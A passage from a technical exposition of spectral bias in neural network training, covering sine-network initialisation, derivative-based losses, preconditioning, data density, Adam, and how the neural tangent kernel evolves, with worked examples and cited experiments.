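where s² is the variance of the values that enter the sine. SIREN's original choice is c = √6. The variance s² then settles near 0.8, and the factor is about 1.2. Ten extra layers multiply the gradient variance by about 6, and thirty by about 240. Since the average rate is a sum of such variances over the layers, it grows exponentially with depth. So does the slope of the network's output with respect to its input, and a deep SIREN therefore starts out as a rapidly oscillating function.

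With c = √3 and no biases, s² shrinks slowly towards zero as depth increases, and the factor becomes exactly 1. For small z, sin z is close to z, so the deeper layers are almost linear and add few new frequencies. ω_0 then sets an upper limit on the frequencies at any depth, and Combette and colleagues recommend placing it at the Nyquist frequency. With a factor of 1, the average rate should in theory grow in proportion to depth. It did so in networks of width 256 with a related choice of weights that also has a factor of 1. With the recommended choice, the rates seemed to level off, which Combette and colleagues attribute to how slowly s² approaches zero. PyTorch's default weights have a factor of about one third, and the initial function becomes nearly flat as depth increases.

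The starting weights also affected the shapes of the modes. Combette and colleagues computed the kernels of sine networks on 512 evenly spaced points of an interval and compared the modes with Fourier waves. With the recommended weights, the two matched almost perfectly below ω_0, and lower frequencies had higher rates. With the original weights, the match worsened as they added layers, and the fastest modes increasingly contained high frequencies. The deepest of these networks had largely lost the usual spectral bias, but their new behaviour was no better.

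In one test, Combette and colleagues fitted networks with ten hidden layers to a 128 × 128 image and evaluated them on a 512 × 512 grid. The original SIREN produced noise between the training pixels, while the recommended version kept edges sharp without adding noise. They then added noise above the Nyquist frequency to the training pixels. The recommended version had a much larger training error than the other networks but a smaller error on the clean image, so its remaining bias helped it avoid fitting the noise. However, the original weights did best on Burgers' equation, whose solution develops a steep front, and the recommended version performed badly when the layers had only 32 units.

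### Losses that contain derivatives

The methods above change the kernel, but the loss can also change the rates. Physics-informed networks learn to solve a differential equation by minimising the amount by which their output violates it. Let D be a linear differential operator with constant coefficients, and let the equation be Du = h, where u is the unknown solution and h is given. On a circle, which has no boundary, the loss is half the average of |Dr|², with r = f − u as before. Gradient flow moves each parameter at the speed

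dθ_p/dt = −⟨D(∂f/∂θ_p), Dr⟩ = −⟨∂f/∂θ_p, D\*Dr⟩

where D\* is the adjoint of D, which integration by parts produces. Combining the parameters' effects on the output gives

dr/dt = −T D\*D r

Differentiating a wave only multiplies it by a number, so D e_k = s(k) e_k. The number s(k) is the operator's Fourier symbol, which is ik for the first derivative and −k² for the second. The rate of frequency k therefore changes from λ_k to

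λ_k · |s(k)|²

Take a network with a smooth activation function whose rates under the ordinary loss are 1/k² over the range of interest:

| Quantity in the loss | Rate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1/k² | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| dr/dx | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d²r/dx² | k² | 1 | 4 | 100 |

Training on the first derivative cancels the bias toward low frequencies, and training on the second reverses it, so that high frequencies learn faster. In the second case, the highest frequencies also limit the step size, so the low frequencies learn slowly for the same reason that high ones usually do. The constant mode has rate zero in both cases because differentiation removes it, so an initial or boundary condition has to determine it.

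Other operators have symbols that vanish at more frequencies. The transport equation u_t + c u_x = 0, for example, describes a shape that moves at speed c without changing. Its symbol is zero along a line in two-dimensional frequency space, and the waves on that line are exactly those that satisfy the equation. Every solution is a combination of these waves, so the loss inside the domain gives a rate of zero to all the frequencies in the solution. The initial and boundary conditions have to select the right combination, and they also couple the modes.

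*Operator-informed initialization for Fourier features physics-informed neural networks* (Molina, Perdikaris and colleagues, 2026) combines the effects of the loss and the first layer. If the first layer's frequencies stay fixed, the loss inside the domain contributes a learning rate of ρ(ξ)p(ξ) at frequency ξ, where ρ is the probability density from which the first layer's frequencies are drawn and p = |s|². Training the first layer adds a term that spreads error between neighbouring frequencies, in proportion to the variance of the initial output weights.

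Making ρ proportional to 1/p would equalise these rates. Molina and colleagues tried a version of this and found that it did worse than the density they recommend, which is proportional to e^(−σp) for some constant σ. Near the zeros of p, the inverse density becomes so large that the network's frequencies cover too narrow a range. The recommended density makes the rates proportional to p·e^(−σp), so they still vary with frequency and are still zero wherever p is zero. Its main benefit may be that it supplies many waves at the frequencies the solution needs and few at frequencies with very high curvature, which would force a small step size.

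The learning rates in their experiments support the second part of that explanation. They trained two-layer networks with 2,000 units by gradient descent on a 100 × 100 grid, drawing frequencies either from a Gaussian distribution or from the operator-informed one:

| Equation | Learning rate, Gaussian | Learning rate, operator-informed |
|---|---|---|
| Helmholtz | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Wave, two frequencies | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
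| Transport, single pulse | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Laplace | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Heat, single frequency | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Burgers | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The first three equations have symbols that vanish along lines or a circle, and the operator-informed distribution allowed steps 200 to about 1,000 times larger. Accuracy also improved most on these three. For Laplace's equation, the symbol vanishes only at frequency zero and grows equally in all directions, so the operator-informed distribution resembles a Gaussian, and the two performed about equally well.

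But step size can't be the whole explanation. With Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each parameter, the new distribution gave more accurate solutions to the Helmholtz equation even though its learning rate was lower (0.001 against 0.005).

The loss can also fall quickly while the solution remains inaccurate. On a transport problem with two frequencies, Molina and colleagues found that Gaussian distributions with standard deviations between 8 and 12 often led to a small training loss but a large error in the solution, while values between 2 and 6 were much more reliable. A wider distribution includes more high-frequency waves near the line where the symbol vanishes. These waves nearly satisfy the equation, so they add little to the loss even when they don't belong to the solution.

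### Dividing by the predicted rates

A differential operator multiplies the rates by factors set by the equation, but with preconditioning we can choose the factors. The natural choice is 1/λ_k, which gives every mode a rate of 1, so each loses 99% of its error in 4.6 units of time. Without preconditioning, frequency 5 of the circle network takes 1,140 units.

Kalvankar tested this on the circle kernel with n randomly placed training inputs and a target that combined frequencies 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7. Random placement makes the Fourier waves only approximately independent, so the test shows whether the predicted rates are still accurate enough to be useful. At each moment, the method applies the kernel operator to the residual, extracts the waves in a chosen low-frequency block and divides each by its predicted rate, with a correction of order 1/n for the finite sample. A second version measures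 how the operator acts on the block for the actual sample and inverts that measured action instead, which also removes the mixing between waves in the block.

The condition number measures how unevenly a matrix stretches different directions, and it is 1 if all rates are equal and the modes are orthogonal. Kalvankar found these values for the block:

| Training inputs | Before | After dividing by predicted rates |
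|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 340.8 | 2.27 |
| 4,096 | 329.5 | 1.36 |
| 32,768 | 325.7 | 1.10 |

The values before the correction are close to λ_0/λ_8 = 324, so they mostly reflect the spread of the rates and hardly depend on the sample. For a symmetric matrix with condition number 329.5, gradient descent with the best constant step size needs up to about 760 steps to remove 99% of the error, compared with three steps for a condition number of 1.36. Inverting the measured block gave slightly more uniform decay, but the two final fits were almost indistinguishable. Nearly all of the difference in speed between frequencies therefore came from the rates in the formula, and very little from the irregular placement of the inputs.

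Kalvankar ran this test on the equation for the infinite-width kernel, not on a network with adjustable weights. In a real network, we could get a similar effect by multiplying the residual's frequency-k component by 1/λ_k before computing the gradient. That would work only while the kernel stays close to the one used to calculate the rates. It would also amplify any high-frequency noise in the training data.

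To use the method, one must know in advance which frequencies matter. When Kalvankar added frequencies 10 and 12 to the target but left them out of the block, the errors at those frequencies stayed near their starting size, because the method discards everything outside the block. The errors at frequencies inside the block also levelled off at a higher value than before. Single and double precision gave nearly the same result, so rounding was not the cause. Kalvankar suspects that the uncorrected frequencies leaked into the block through the randomly placed inputs, but did not isolate the mechanism.

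## What couples the modes while the kernel stays fixed

In Kalvankar's test, error at some frequencies may have spread to others even though the kernel never changed. This can happen when the kernel or the training inputs lack shift symmetry, because the independent modes are then generally not sine and cosine waves, so individual frequencies no longer have their own learning rates.

### Uneven data

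Take inputs on a circle and a frozen, shift-symmetric kernel with rates λ_k. Let p(x) be the density of training inputs relative to a uniform spread, so that p averages 1 and p(x) = 2 means twice as much data as average. The residual obeys

dr(x)/dt = −avg over x' of K(x − x') p(x') r(x')

where the average is uniform over the circle. The right-hand side convolves the kernel with the product p·r. The convolution multiplies frequency k by λ_k, as it did for uniform data. The product mixes frequencies, because e^(imx) times e^(ilx) is e^(i(m+l)x). Writing p̂ and r̂ for the Fourier coefficients of p and r,

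dr̂(k)/dt = −λ_k Σ_l p̂(k − l) r̂(l)

For uniform data only p̂(0) = 1 is nonzero, and each frequency decays exponentially. For any other density, the error at frequency l affects frequency k with a weight p̂(k − l) that depends only on the difference between them. With p(x) = 1 + ε cos x, each mode feels only its two neighbours:

dr̂(k)/dt = −λ_k [ r̂(k) + (ε/2) r̂(k − 1) + (ε/2) r̂(k + 1) ]

Because of the factor λ_k in front, a slow mode affects a fast one more than the fast one affects it. In the circle network with trainable biases, frequency 2 learns seven times as fast as frequency 3. To first order in ε, with ε = 0.2, an initial error in cos 3x of amplitude 1 produces an error in cos 2x that reaches −0.07 at time 29. The same initial error in cos 2x produces an error in cos 3x that never gets larger than 0.01. The fast mode's error settles at a small fraction of its slow neighbour's,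 and from then on shrinks only as fast as the neighbour's does.

The density-weighted operator still has its own independent modes. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, derived them for a two-layer ReLU network on a circle whose data density is constant within each of several regions. In a region of density p, each mode is a cosine with a frequency proportional to √p. A rough argument gives the same result. A wave of frequency κ learns there at a rate proportional to p/κ², because more data speeds up learning and the kernel's rates fall as 1/κ². Each mode has a single rate everywhere, so p/κ² must be equal in all regions. For example, a mode that oscillates at frequency 10 in one region oscillates at frequency 20 where the data are four times as dense.

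A pure wave cos κx on the whole circle is a mixture of these modes. Basri and colleagues proved that learning it takes on the order of κ²/p\* steps, up to logarithmic factors, where p\* is the lowest density on the circle. They also trained a network on three regions with densities in the ratio 1:2:4, and the learning speeds were in the ratio 1:1.96:3.89. When one half of a sphere had 2, 3 or 4 times the density of the other, the speed ratios were only 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99, which they attributed to sampling.

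Uneven data density matters for early stopping, which is meant to halt training before the network fits the noise. In the time a network needs to learn frequency κ in a sparse region, it learns frequency 2κ where the data are four times as dense. By the time it has learned the signal in the sparse region, it may already have fitted noise in the dense one.

If we know the density p of the training inputs, we can undo its effect by weighting the loss. Yu, Yang and Townsend (2022), in *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data*, give each of the n training inputs x_i a weight such as 1/(n·p(x_i)), so that the weighted sum approximates an integral over the uniform circle or sphere. They prove that the theory for uniform data then holds up to the error of that approximation. However, the largest step size their theorem allows is inversely proportional to the largest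 weight, so a few isolated inputs can force small steps for the whole training set.

### A missing point

In the four-point example, the kernel was 1 between an input and itself, 0.5 between neighbours and 0.2 between opposite points, and the rates were 0.55, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05. Remove x_3 from the training set. The kernel matrix for x_0, x_1 and x_2 is

| | x_0 | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
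| x_1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x_2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Dividing by three, the number of inputs, gives these modes and rates:

- (1, 1.23, 1), with rate 0.60
- (1, 0, −1), with rate 0.27
- (1, −1.63, 1), with rate 0.13

The middle pattern is an ordinary one-cycle wave, and it survives because of a mirror symmetry. Swapping x_0 and x_2 changes neither the kernel nor the set of inputs, and (1, 0, −1) is the only pattern, up to scale, that changes sign under the swap. The operator has nothing to mix it with. The constant and alternating patterns both stay the same under the swap, so the operator can mix them, and it does. An error that starts at 1 on every training input no longer stays constant across them:

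| Time | Each of four inputs | x_0 and x_2, with x_3 missing | x_1, with x_3 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.087 | −0.013 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.024 | −0.033 |
| 20 | 0.00002 | 0.006 | −0.010 |

By time 10 the error is mostly an alternating pattern, although it started with none. The constant error produced this pattern, which now dominates because it decays more slowly.

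*The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay, 2026) shows the same effect in a model whose only trainable parameters are the amplitudes of sine waves. If the sine waves are orthogonal over the sample points, every amplitude converges at the same rate. Otherwise, the amplitudes affect each other, and the error in one can rise before it falls.

The density formula also covers finite training sets if we treat p as a set of equal spikes, one at each input. The weight p̂(m) is then the average of e^(−imx) over the training inputs. For N evenly spaced inputs, it is zero unless m is a multiple of N, so the only remaining coupling is between aliased frequencies. If one of the N inputs is missing, the weights that were zero have size 1/(N − 1). If the N inputs are random, these weights are typically about 1/√N. With 1,000 inputs, one missing input couples the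 frequencies with weight 0.001, and random placement couples them about thirty times as strongly.

### Random inputs and random weights

Kalvankar proves bounds for the circle network with random inputs. They cover a fixed block of low frequencies and an infinitely wide network. Apart from logarithmic factors, the unwanted coupling within the block and the errors in the rates shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. The rates also need a small correction, because on a random sample every other wave looks slightly like wave k. The corrected rate is

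(1 − 1/n) λ_k + K(0)/n

where K(0) is the kernel between an input and itself, 1.5 in this network. With 4,096 inputs the correction hardly affects the lowest frequencies, but it raises the rate of frequency 7 by about 18%.

In Kalvankar's simulation with 4,096 random inputs, the amplitudes followed the corrected rates closely over the first 200 steps, but over 2,000 steps the higher-frequency modes began to depart from the prediction. The density formula explains why the departure comes late. Early on, a mode's own error is large and drives most of its change. The coupling weights are about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so once a mode has shrunk to a percent or two of the slower modes' amplitude, they affect it as much as its own error does, and exponential decay no longer describes its learning well.

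The same formula predicts the floor in Kalvankar's preconditioning test. The errors at frequencies 10 and 12 stayed near their starting size, so they should keep the errors in the corrected modes from falling below a small fraction of that size.

Finite width breaks the other symmetry, since only the average kernel over random starting weights is exactly shift-symmetric. Kalvankar proves that for a frozen kernel of width m, the errors in a fixed low-frequency block are at most of order 1/√m, again ignoring logarithms. In 100 random initialisations at each width, the actual errors fell steadily with width and were far below this bound. The kernel's modes also lined up better with the Fourier waves as width grew, and higher frequencies generally needed more width. Frequency 2 was an exception that aligned best of all, and Kalvankar does not explain why.

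Kalvankar's main argument is that high frequencies are disturbed first because their rates are small. The bound allows the same absolute error at every frequency, and an error of 0.01 is 3% of frequency 1's rate but 89% of frequency 3's. This probably overstates the problem, because a hidden unit that contributes little to two frequencies also contributes little to the coupling between them. That coupling should be of order √(λ_k λ_l / m), which falls along with the rates. Kalvankar also points out that high frequencies have similar rates. This seems to me the better explanation, because even a small coupling can thoroughly mix two modes whose rates are close. With 1,000 hidden units, the coupling is roughly 1% of the difference in rates for frequencies 2 and 4, but 8% for frequencies 10 and 12. Kalvankar did not test the two explanations separately.

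*Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (Bowman and Montúfar, 2022) bounds the combined effects of finite data, finite width and the kernel's movement. The bound holds over the whole input space for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with smooth activation functions. It guarantees that the network stays within a fixed accuracy up to time T if the width is of order T⁴ and the number of random inputs is of order T², ignoring logarithms. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the width in the theorem by sixteen and the number of inputs by four. If rates fall as 1/k², learning frequency k takes a time of order k², so the width in the theorem grows at least as fast as k⁸.

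### Edges

An interval has no shift symmetry, but we can treat it as part of a circle with no data on the rest. If the data fill exactly half the circle, the coupling weights between frequencies that differ by 1, 3 and 5 have magnitudes 0.64, 0.21 and 0.13. These weights fall only in inverse proportion to the difference, so frequencies that are far apart still affect each other.

The waves of that larger circle are a poor basis for data on an interval, however, and the effect of an edge is easier to see directly. With the kernel e^(−|x−x'|) and inputs spread uniformly over an interval of length 10, a constant error of 1 begins to shrink at speed 0.20 in the middle but only 0.10 at the ends, because an input at the end has neighbours on one side only. The error therefore does not stay constant across the interval, so the constant pattern cannot be a mode.

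For this kernel, differentiating the eigenfunction equation twice shows that the modes are still sines and cosines, but the edges determine their frequencies. The mode that learns fastest is an arch that covers about 0.42 of a cycle and is a quarter as high at the ends as in the middle. Well inside a long interval, a wave that is short compared with the interval behaves much as it would on a circle. It departs from that behaviour mainly within about one kernel range of each end.

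### Cross-entropy

For classification into two classes, a network's output f usually stands for the log-odds, and the predicted probability is σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). With cross-entropy loss and a target probability q(x), the output of a frozen-kernel model obeys

df/dt = −T( σ(f) − q )

Here the nonlinear function σ mixes the frequencies. For small outputs, σ(f) is approximately ½ + f/4 − f³/48. When f = cos x, the cubic term adds a cos 3x component with amplitude 0.005. As the outputs grow, σ(f) approaches a square wave, whose frequency-3 component is a third as large as its frequency-1 component. The coupling is therefore weak early in training and strengthens as the outputs grow.

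If every target probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, the outputs have finite final values, and we can linearise near them. Let r now be the difference between the output and its final value. Since the slope of σ at the solution is q(1 − q),

dr/dt = −T( q(1 − q) r )

This is the equation for uneven data, with q(1 − q) in place of the density. An input with target probability 0.99 has about 1/25 the weight of one at 0.5, so near the end of training the network behaves as if it had little data wherever the right answer is nearly certain. The Fourier modes learn independently again only if q(1 − q) is the same everywhere.

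### Momentum and Adam

Gradient descent with momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. For a linearised network and squared loss, the amplitude of mode k after n steps satisfies

c_k(n + 1) = (1 + β − ηλ_k) c_k(n) − β c_k(n − 1)

Momentum therefore keeps the modes independent but changes how they decay. If ηλ_k is above (1 − √β)² and the step size is stable, the mode oscillates around zero and its amplitude is multiplied by about √β each step, whatever its rate.

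With momentum β = 0.9, the threshold is 0.0026. In the circle network with η = 1, the errors at frequencies 0 to 6 all oscillate and shrink by about 5% per step, so the usual order in which these frequencies learn largely disappears. The error at frequency 5 falls to 1% in about 100 steps instead of 1,130. Errors at much higher frequencies don't oscillate, but they shrink about ten times as fast as they would without momentum. Because momentum alone can make an error oscillate, a change of sign during training doesn't by itself show that modes are coupled.

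Adam is different, because it gives each parameter its own step size. Ainslie and colleagues describe this with a rescaled kernel,

K(x, x') = Σ_p s_p · ∂f(x)/∂θ_p · ∂f(x')/∂θ_p

where s_p is one over the recent size of that parameter's gradient plus a small constant. While the factors s_p stay fixed, this kernel has independent modes like any other. But the cross-frequency effects of different parameters cancel only if the parameters carry suitable weights, and Adam's weights can spoil the cancellation.

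Consider the encoding (cos x, sin x). With equal step sizes, the first-layer gradients contribute the factor cos x cos x' + sin x sin x' = cos(x − x'). If Adam takes steps twice as large for the weights on the first coordinate, the factor becomes

2 cos x cos x' + sin x sin x' = 1.5 cos(x − x') + 0.5 cos(x + x')

The last term depends on the positions of the two inputs, not only on the distance between them, and it couples frequencies that differ by 2. Adam treats the coordinate axes as special, and a rotation moves those axes.

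How much the factors s_p break the kernel's symmetry depends on the architecture and the stage of training. In a convolutional network with wrap-around edges, the derivative with respect to each parameter shifts with the input, so the kernel keeps its symmetry whatever the values of s_p. In two of the networks that Ainslie and colleagues trained to very small errors, the constant in Adam's denominator was larger than the gradient term for at least 93.5% of the parameters by the end of training. For those parameters, the values of s_p differ by at most a factor of two, and Adam acts much like gradient descent with a very large step size. Where gradients stay larger, s_p can remain very uneven.

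### Measuring the coupling in a real network

Most of these effects show up in one matrix, which we can compute for any network on a circle. Choose a fine grid of N evenly spaced points. Compute the kernel between each grid point x and each of the n training inputs x_i, and then

M(k, l) = (1/(Nn)) Σ_x Σ_i e^(−ikx) K(x, x_i) e^(ilx_i)

If the kernel is frozen and the loss is squared error, the residual's Fourier coefficients obey dr̂(k)/dt = −Σ_l M(k, l) r̂(l). Each diagonal entry M(k, k) is the rate at which error at frequency k would decay without coupling. An off-diagonal entry M(k, l) measures how strongly error at frequency l changes the error at frequency k. The matrix accounts for uneven or missing inputs and for finite width, and for Adam if the kernel includes the factors s_p.

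To judge whether an off-diagonal entry is small, compare it with the difference between the two rates. If k is the faster mode and the coupling is weak, its error ends up at about

M(k, l) / (M(k, k) − M(l, l))

times the error at frequency l, with the opposite sign. In the example with ε = 0.2, the entry that feeds frequency 3 into frequency 2 is 0.0079 and the rates differ by 0.068, so the ratio is 0.12. If the rates are nearly equal, a tiny entry can give a large ratio. The mixing then builds up slowly, roughly as M(k, l) times the training time, so it may not matter over a short run.

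A small sum of squared off-diagonal entries in the kernel does not show that sine waves learn independently, because even very small entries could completely mix waves that learn at nearly the same rate. Ainslie and colleagues found an example when they trained several networks with Adam to solve a discretised Poisson equation on 128 grid points, then examined the final kernels in the sine basis. One fully connected network had a kernel close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so nearly all of the sum of its squared entries came from the diagonal. Yet each of the kernel's eigenvectors was spread over about 43 sine waves, as random directions would be. By contrast, a linear network built from sine transforms and trained on smooth inputs had a kernel whose eigenvectors were single sine waves with clearly different rates.

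The difference is easy to miss in a plot of relative error. In the fully connected network, the absolute error was about the same at every frequency above the lowest few, and it fell at all of them together. But the true solution has much less content at high frequencies, so the relative error still grew steeply with frequency, which looked like ordinary spectral bias. Plotting the absolute error at several times during training shows whether the network learns high frequencies more slowly.

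## What happens when the kernel changes during training

While the kernel stays fixed, the error obeys a linear equation with constant coefficients, even if uneven data or finite width couples its Fourier modes. In a real network the kernel depends on the parameters, so training changes it. The error's decay rates then change over time in a way that depends on the target.

### An equation for the kernel

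The chain rule gives the kernel's speed in the same way as it gave the residual's. Under gradient flow with N training inputs,

dK_t(x, x')/dt = −(1/N) Σ_i K_t⁽³⁾(x, x', x_i) · r(x_i, t)

where

K_t⁽³⁾(x, x', x'') = Σ_p ∂K_t(x, x')/∂θ_p · ∂f(x'')/∂θ_p

K⁽³⁾ is a third-order tensor, a table of numbers indexed by three inputs. It measures how much a training step at x'' changes the kernel between x and x'. For the two-layer network f(x) = abx, it equals 4ab·xx'x'', so the kernel's rate of change is zero while the output is zero everywhere.

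K⁽³⁾ also changes, at a rate that depends on the residual and a fourth-order tensor K⁽⁴⁾, and so on without end. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, call this chain of equations the neural tangent hierarchy and prove that its higher-order tensors are small in wide networks. With m units per layer, K⁽³⁾ starts at order 1/m and K⁽⁴⁾ is also of order 1/m, up to logarithmic factors. The kernel therefore changes at a rate of at most order (1 + t)/m at time t.

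K⁽³⁾ starts this small because the random signs of the output weights make most of its terms cancel. K⁽⁴⁾ has no such cancellation, so it produces most of the systematic change in the kernel.

Integrated over a long time t, the bound on the kernel's speed allows the kernel to change by about t²/m, and it holds for t up to slightly below √m. If the rates fall as 1/k², frequency k takes a time of order k² to learn, during which the kernel may change by k⁴/m. Tripling the highest frequency of interest therefore requires 81 times the width for the same guarantee. The theorem requires a smooth activation function and training inputs such that any small set of them is linearly independent. The ReLU network on the circle meets neither condition, because ReLU is not smooth at zero and three points in a plane are never linearly independent.

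Computing anything from the hierarchy requires cutting it off somewhere. Holding K constant gives the frozen-kernel model. Holding K⁽⁴⁾ constant instead lets the kernel change, and over a fixed time it reduces the error in the predicted outputs from order 1/m to order 1/m². The size of the tables makes this difficult, since K⁽⁴⁾ has a trillion entries for 1,000 training inputs.

In *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) expand the expected loss in powers of time for models that build a matrix or tensor from a sum of H products of parameters. They write that they know of no earlier work that systematically used such expansions to solve particular models. Their models have a frozen-kernel limit when each product has separate factors, but not when the factors are shared, so that a matrix entry is Σ_k u_ki u_kj.

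For matrices, the lazy-training criterion κ gives a quick explanation. With shared factors, each diagonal entry is a sum of squares, so larger starting weights increase the initial error and the squared derivative at the same rate, and κ stays near ½. With separate factors, random signs keep the starting output small, and κ can fall in proportion to 1/√H.

### How the residual couples the waves

Suppose the inputs are uniform on the circle and both the kernel and K⁽³⁾ are unchanged when all their inputs shift together. Let M(k, l) again measure how strongly error at frequency l drives error at frequency k. To see how M changes, take a residual e^(ijx) of frequency j and average K⁽³⁾ against it. Shifting x and x' by a multiplies this average by e^(ija). The part of the kernel that belongs to M(k, l) is proportional to e^(ikx) e^(−ilx'), which the same shift multiplies by e^(i(k−l)a). Only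 the entries with k − l = j can therefore change:

dM(k, l)/dt = −C(k, l) · r̂(k − l)

where C(k, l) is a Fourier coefficient of K⁽³⁾. An error of frequency j creates coupling between frequencies that differ by j. A constant error changes the rates M(k, k) but couples nothing. For the waves to stay independent, K⁽³⁾ must respect the symmetry and the residual must be the same all round the circle, which rules out nearly every target of interest.

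K⁽⁴⁾ acts through products of two residuals. If it has the symmetry, an error cos jx changes the rates and also couples frequencies that differ by 2j. One linear unit, f = a(w·x), is enough to show this. Its inputs are points x = (cos φ, sin φ), and its kernel is

K = a² cos(φ − φ') + (w·x)(w·x')

When a = 1 and w = 0 at the start of training, the kernel is exactly shift-symmetric, and cos φ and sin φ both have the rate 0.5. Training on the target cos φ makes only the first component of w grow. Since a² − |w|² stays at 1, training ends with a² = 1.618 and |w|² = 0.618. The rate of cos φ is then (a² + |w|²)/2 = 1.118, while that of sin φ is only a²/2 = 0.809. The network now learns cos φ faster than the same wave shifted by a quarter-turn, so the kernel is no longer shift-symmetric. In complex notation, the kernel now couples frequencies 1 and −1, which differ by 2.

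### Frozen and evolving kernels on the circle

Kalvankar compared frozen and evolving kernels on the circle network with trainable biases. For each width, one version kept the starting kernel and the other let it change. Both fitted the target

1 + 0.9 cos φ − 0.8 sin 2φ + 0.7 cos 3φ + 0.6 cos 4φ − 0.5 sin 5φ − 0.4 sin 6φ

| Width | Lower final loss | Rise in the rates of frequencies 0 and 1 | Movement of the low-frequency part of the kernel |
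|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Evolving | Large | Large |
| 256 | Evolving | Large | Large |
| 512 | Evolving, by less | Smaller | Much smaller |
| 1,024 | Frozen | Much smaller | Much smaller |

The frozen version improved steadily with width, while the evolving version had similar losses across widths. The evolving kernel's advantage therefore disappeared largely because the frozen kernel improved.

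The evolving kernel did better even though several of its higher-frequency modes moved away from the Fourier waves early in training and only partly returned. At width 256, frequencies 5 and 6 moved furthest, while the modes for frequencies 0 and 1 stayed near the Fourier waves. At width 128, the rates of frequency 0 (the constant mode) and frequency 1 grew by a large factor, and that of frequency 2 grew less. The network still learned low frequencies first, and the change in the kernel strengthened this usual bias.

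Kalvankar describes the link between stronger low-frequency rates and lower loss as a correlation that has not been shown to be causal. Small increases in the slow rates may have mattered more than the large increases in the fast ones, because the network already learns the constant mode and frequency 1 very quickly, so the final loss depends mostly on frequencies 3 to 6. Doubling the rate of frequency 3 would raise that rate by only 0.011, which is hard to see on a plot where the constant mode's rate is above 0.5, but it would halve the time the network takes to learn that frequency.

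Kalvankar suggests that the rates of frequencies 0 and 1 rise most because the network represents them most directly. Before the ReLU, each hidden unit computes |w| cos(φ − ψ) + b, which contains only those two frequencies. Training on a target that lacks both frequencies would test this. If their rates still rose the most, the input encoding would be the likely reason.

Kalvankar also repeated the experiment with two other sets of amplitudes. In one, all the waves had amplitude 1. In the other, the original order was reversed, so the highest frequencies had the largest amplitudes. The low-frequency rates rose in all three cases, most for the equal amplitudes and least for the original target.

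The frozen-kernel model offers a possible reason for this order. Removing an error A cos kφ adds a term A²/(2λ_k) to the squared distance the parameters move. With the infinite-width rates, and ignoring the random starting output, these terms total about 390 for the equal amplitudes, 320 for the reversed and 105 for the original, which is the same order as the measured rises. A network with 128 hidden units has 512 parameters, so fitting even the original target would move each parameter by about 0.45 on average, compared with a standard deviation of 1 for the starting weights. At width 1,024, the average movement would be 0.16. This explanation would therefore also account for the effect of width, but three targets are too few to confirm it.

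### Large steps

In the frozen-kernel model, gradient descent diverges once the step size η exceeds 2/λ_max. A real network can survive a larger step because the step also changes the kernel. The product network f = uv shows how. With the target set to zero and K = u² + v², one step of gradient descent gives exactly

f_new = f · (1 − ηK + η²f²)

K_new = K + ηf² · (ηK − 4)

If ηK lies between 2 and 4, a small output grows at first, but every step also shrinks the kernel. Here is a run with η = 1, which the frozen-kernel model allows only for K below 2:

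| Step | Output | Kernel | Output with a frozen kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 2.99 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 2.95 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.70 | 2.79 | −0.80 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| 5 | −0.34 | 0.71 | −3.20 |
| 6 | −0.14 | 0.33 | 6.40 |
| 7 | −0.09 | 0.26 | −12.80 |

The frozen kernel predicts the output well for the first two steps. By step 5, the kernel has fallen below the limit and the network converges. If ηK starts above 4, the kernel also grows, and training diverges.

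Lewkowycz and colleagues named this the catapult mechanism in 2020. According to *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020), they showed that even infinitely wide networks trained with such steps do better than fixed-kernel training. Increasing the width only delays the effect. In a sum of m such products, scaled by 1/√m, the terms η²f² and ηf² are divided by m, so the kernel hardly changes until the output has grown to about √m. If the output starts at 1 and doubles at every step, this takes seven steps for m = 10,000.

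In the edge-of-stability regime, training starts with a step size η below the stability limit set by the starting kernel, but the largest curvature of the loss then rises to 2/η. For squared loss and small residuals, this curvature nearly equals the kernel's largest rate, so the kernel has changed until the step size is only just stable. The outputs begin to oscillate in the fastest directions, which could not be predicted from the starting kernel.

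At the edge of stability, the step size also affects which kernel the network ends up with. To explain why larger steps turned the kernel's fastest modes further towards the target, Jiang and colleagues use the result that the average path of gradient descent at the edge behaves like gradient flow with a penalty on curvature. They connect the fall in curvature with better alignment to the target. In the frozen-kernel model, by contrast, the step size can change the speed of training or make it diverge, but it can't change the modes.

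Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, tested how much this matters for accuracy. They trained a two-layer tanh network with 1,500 hidden units on 2,000 examples with 1,000 coordinates each. The labels depended mainly on one hidden direction in the inputs. All the networks had the same initialisation:

| Method | Step size | Test error | Eigenvalues after training |
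|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient descent | 5 | 0.364 | Almost unchanged |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.369 | Almost unchanged |
| Regression with the starting kernel | – | 0.319 | Unchanged |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | 0.238 | One new large eigenvalue |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | Several large ones and a heavy tail |

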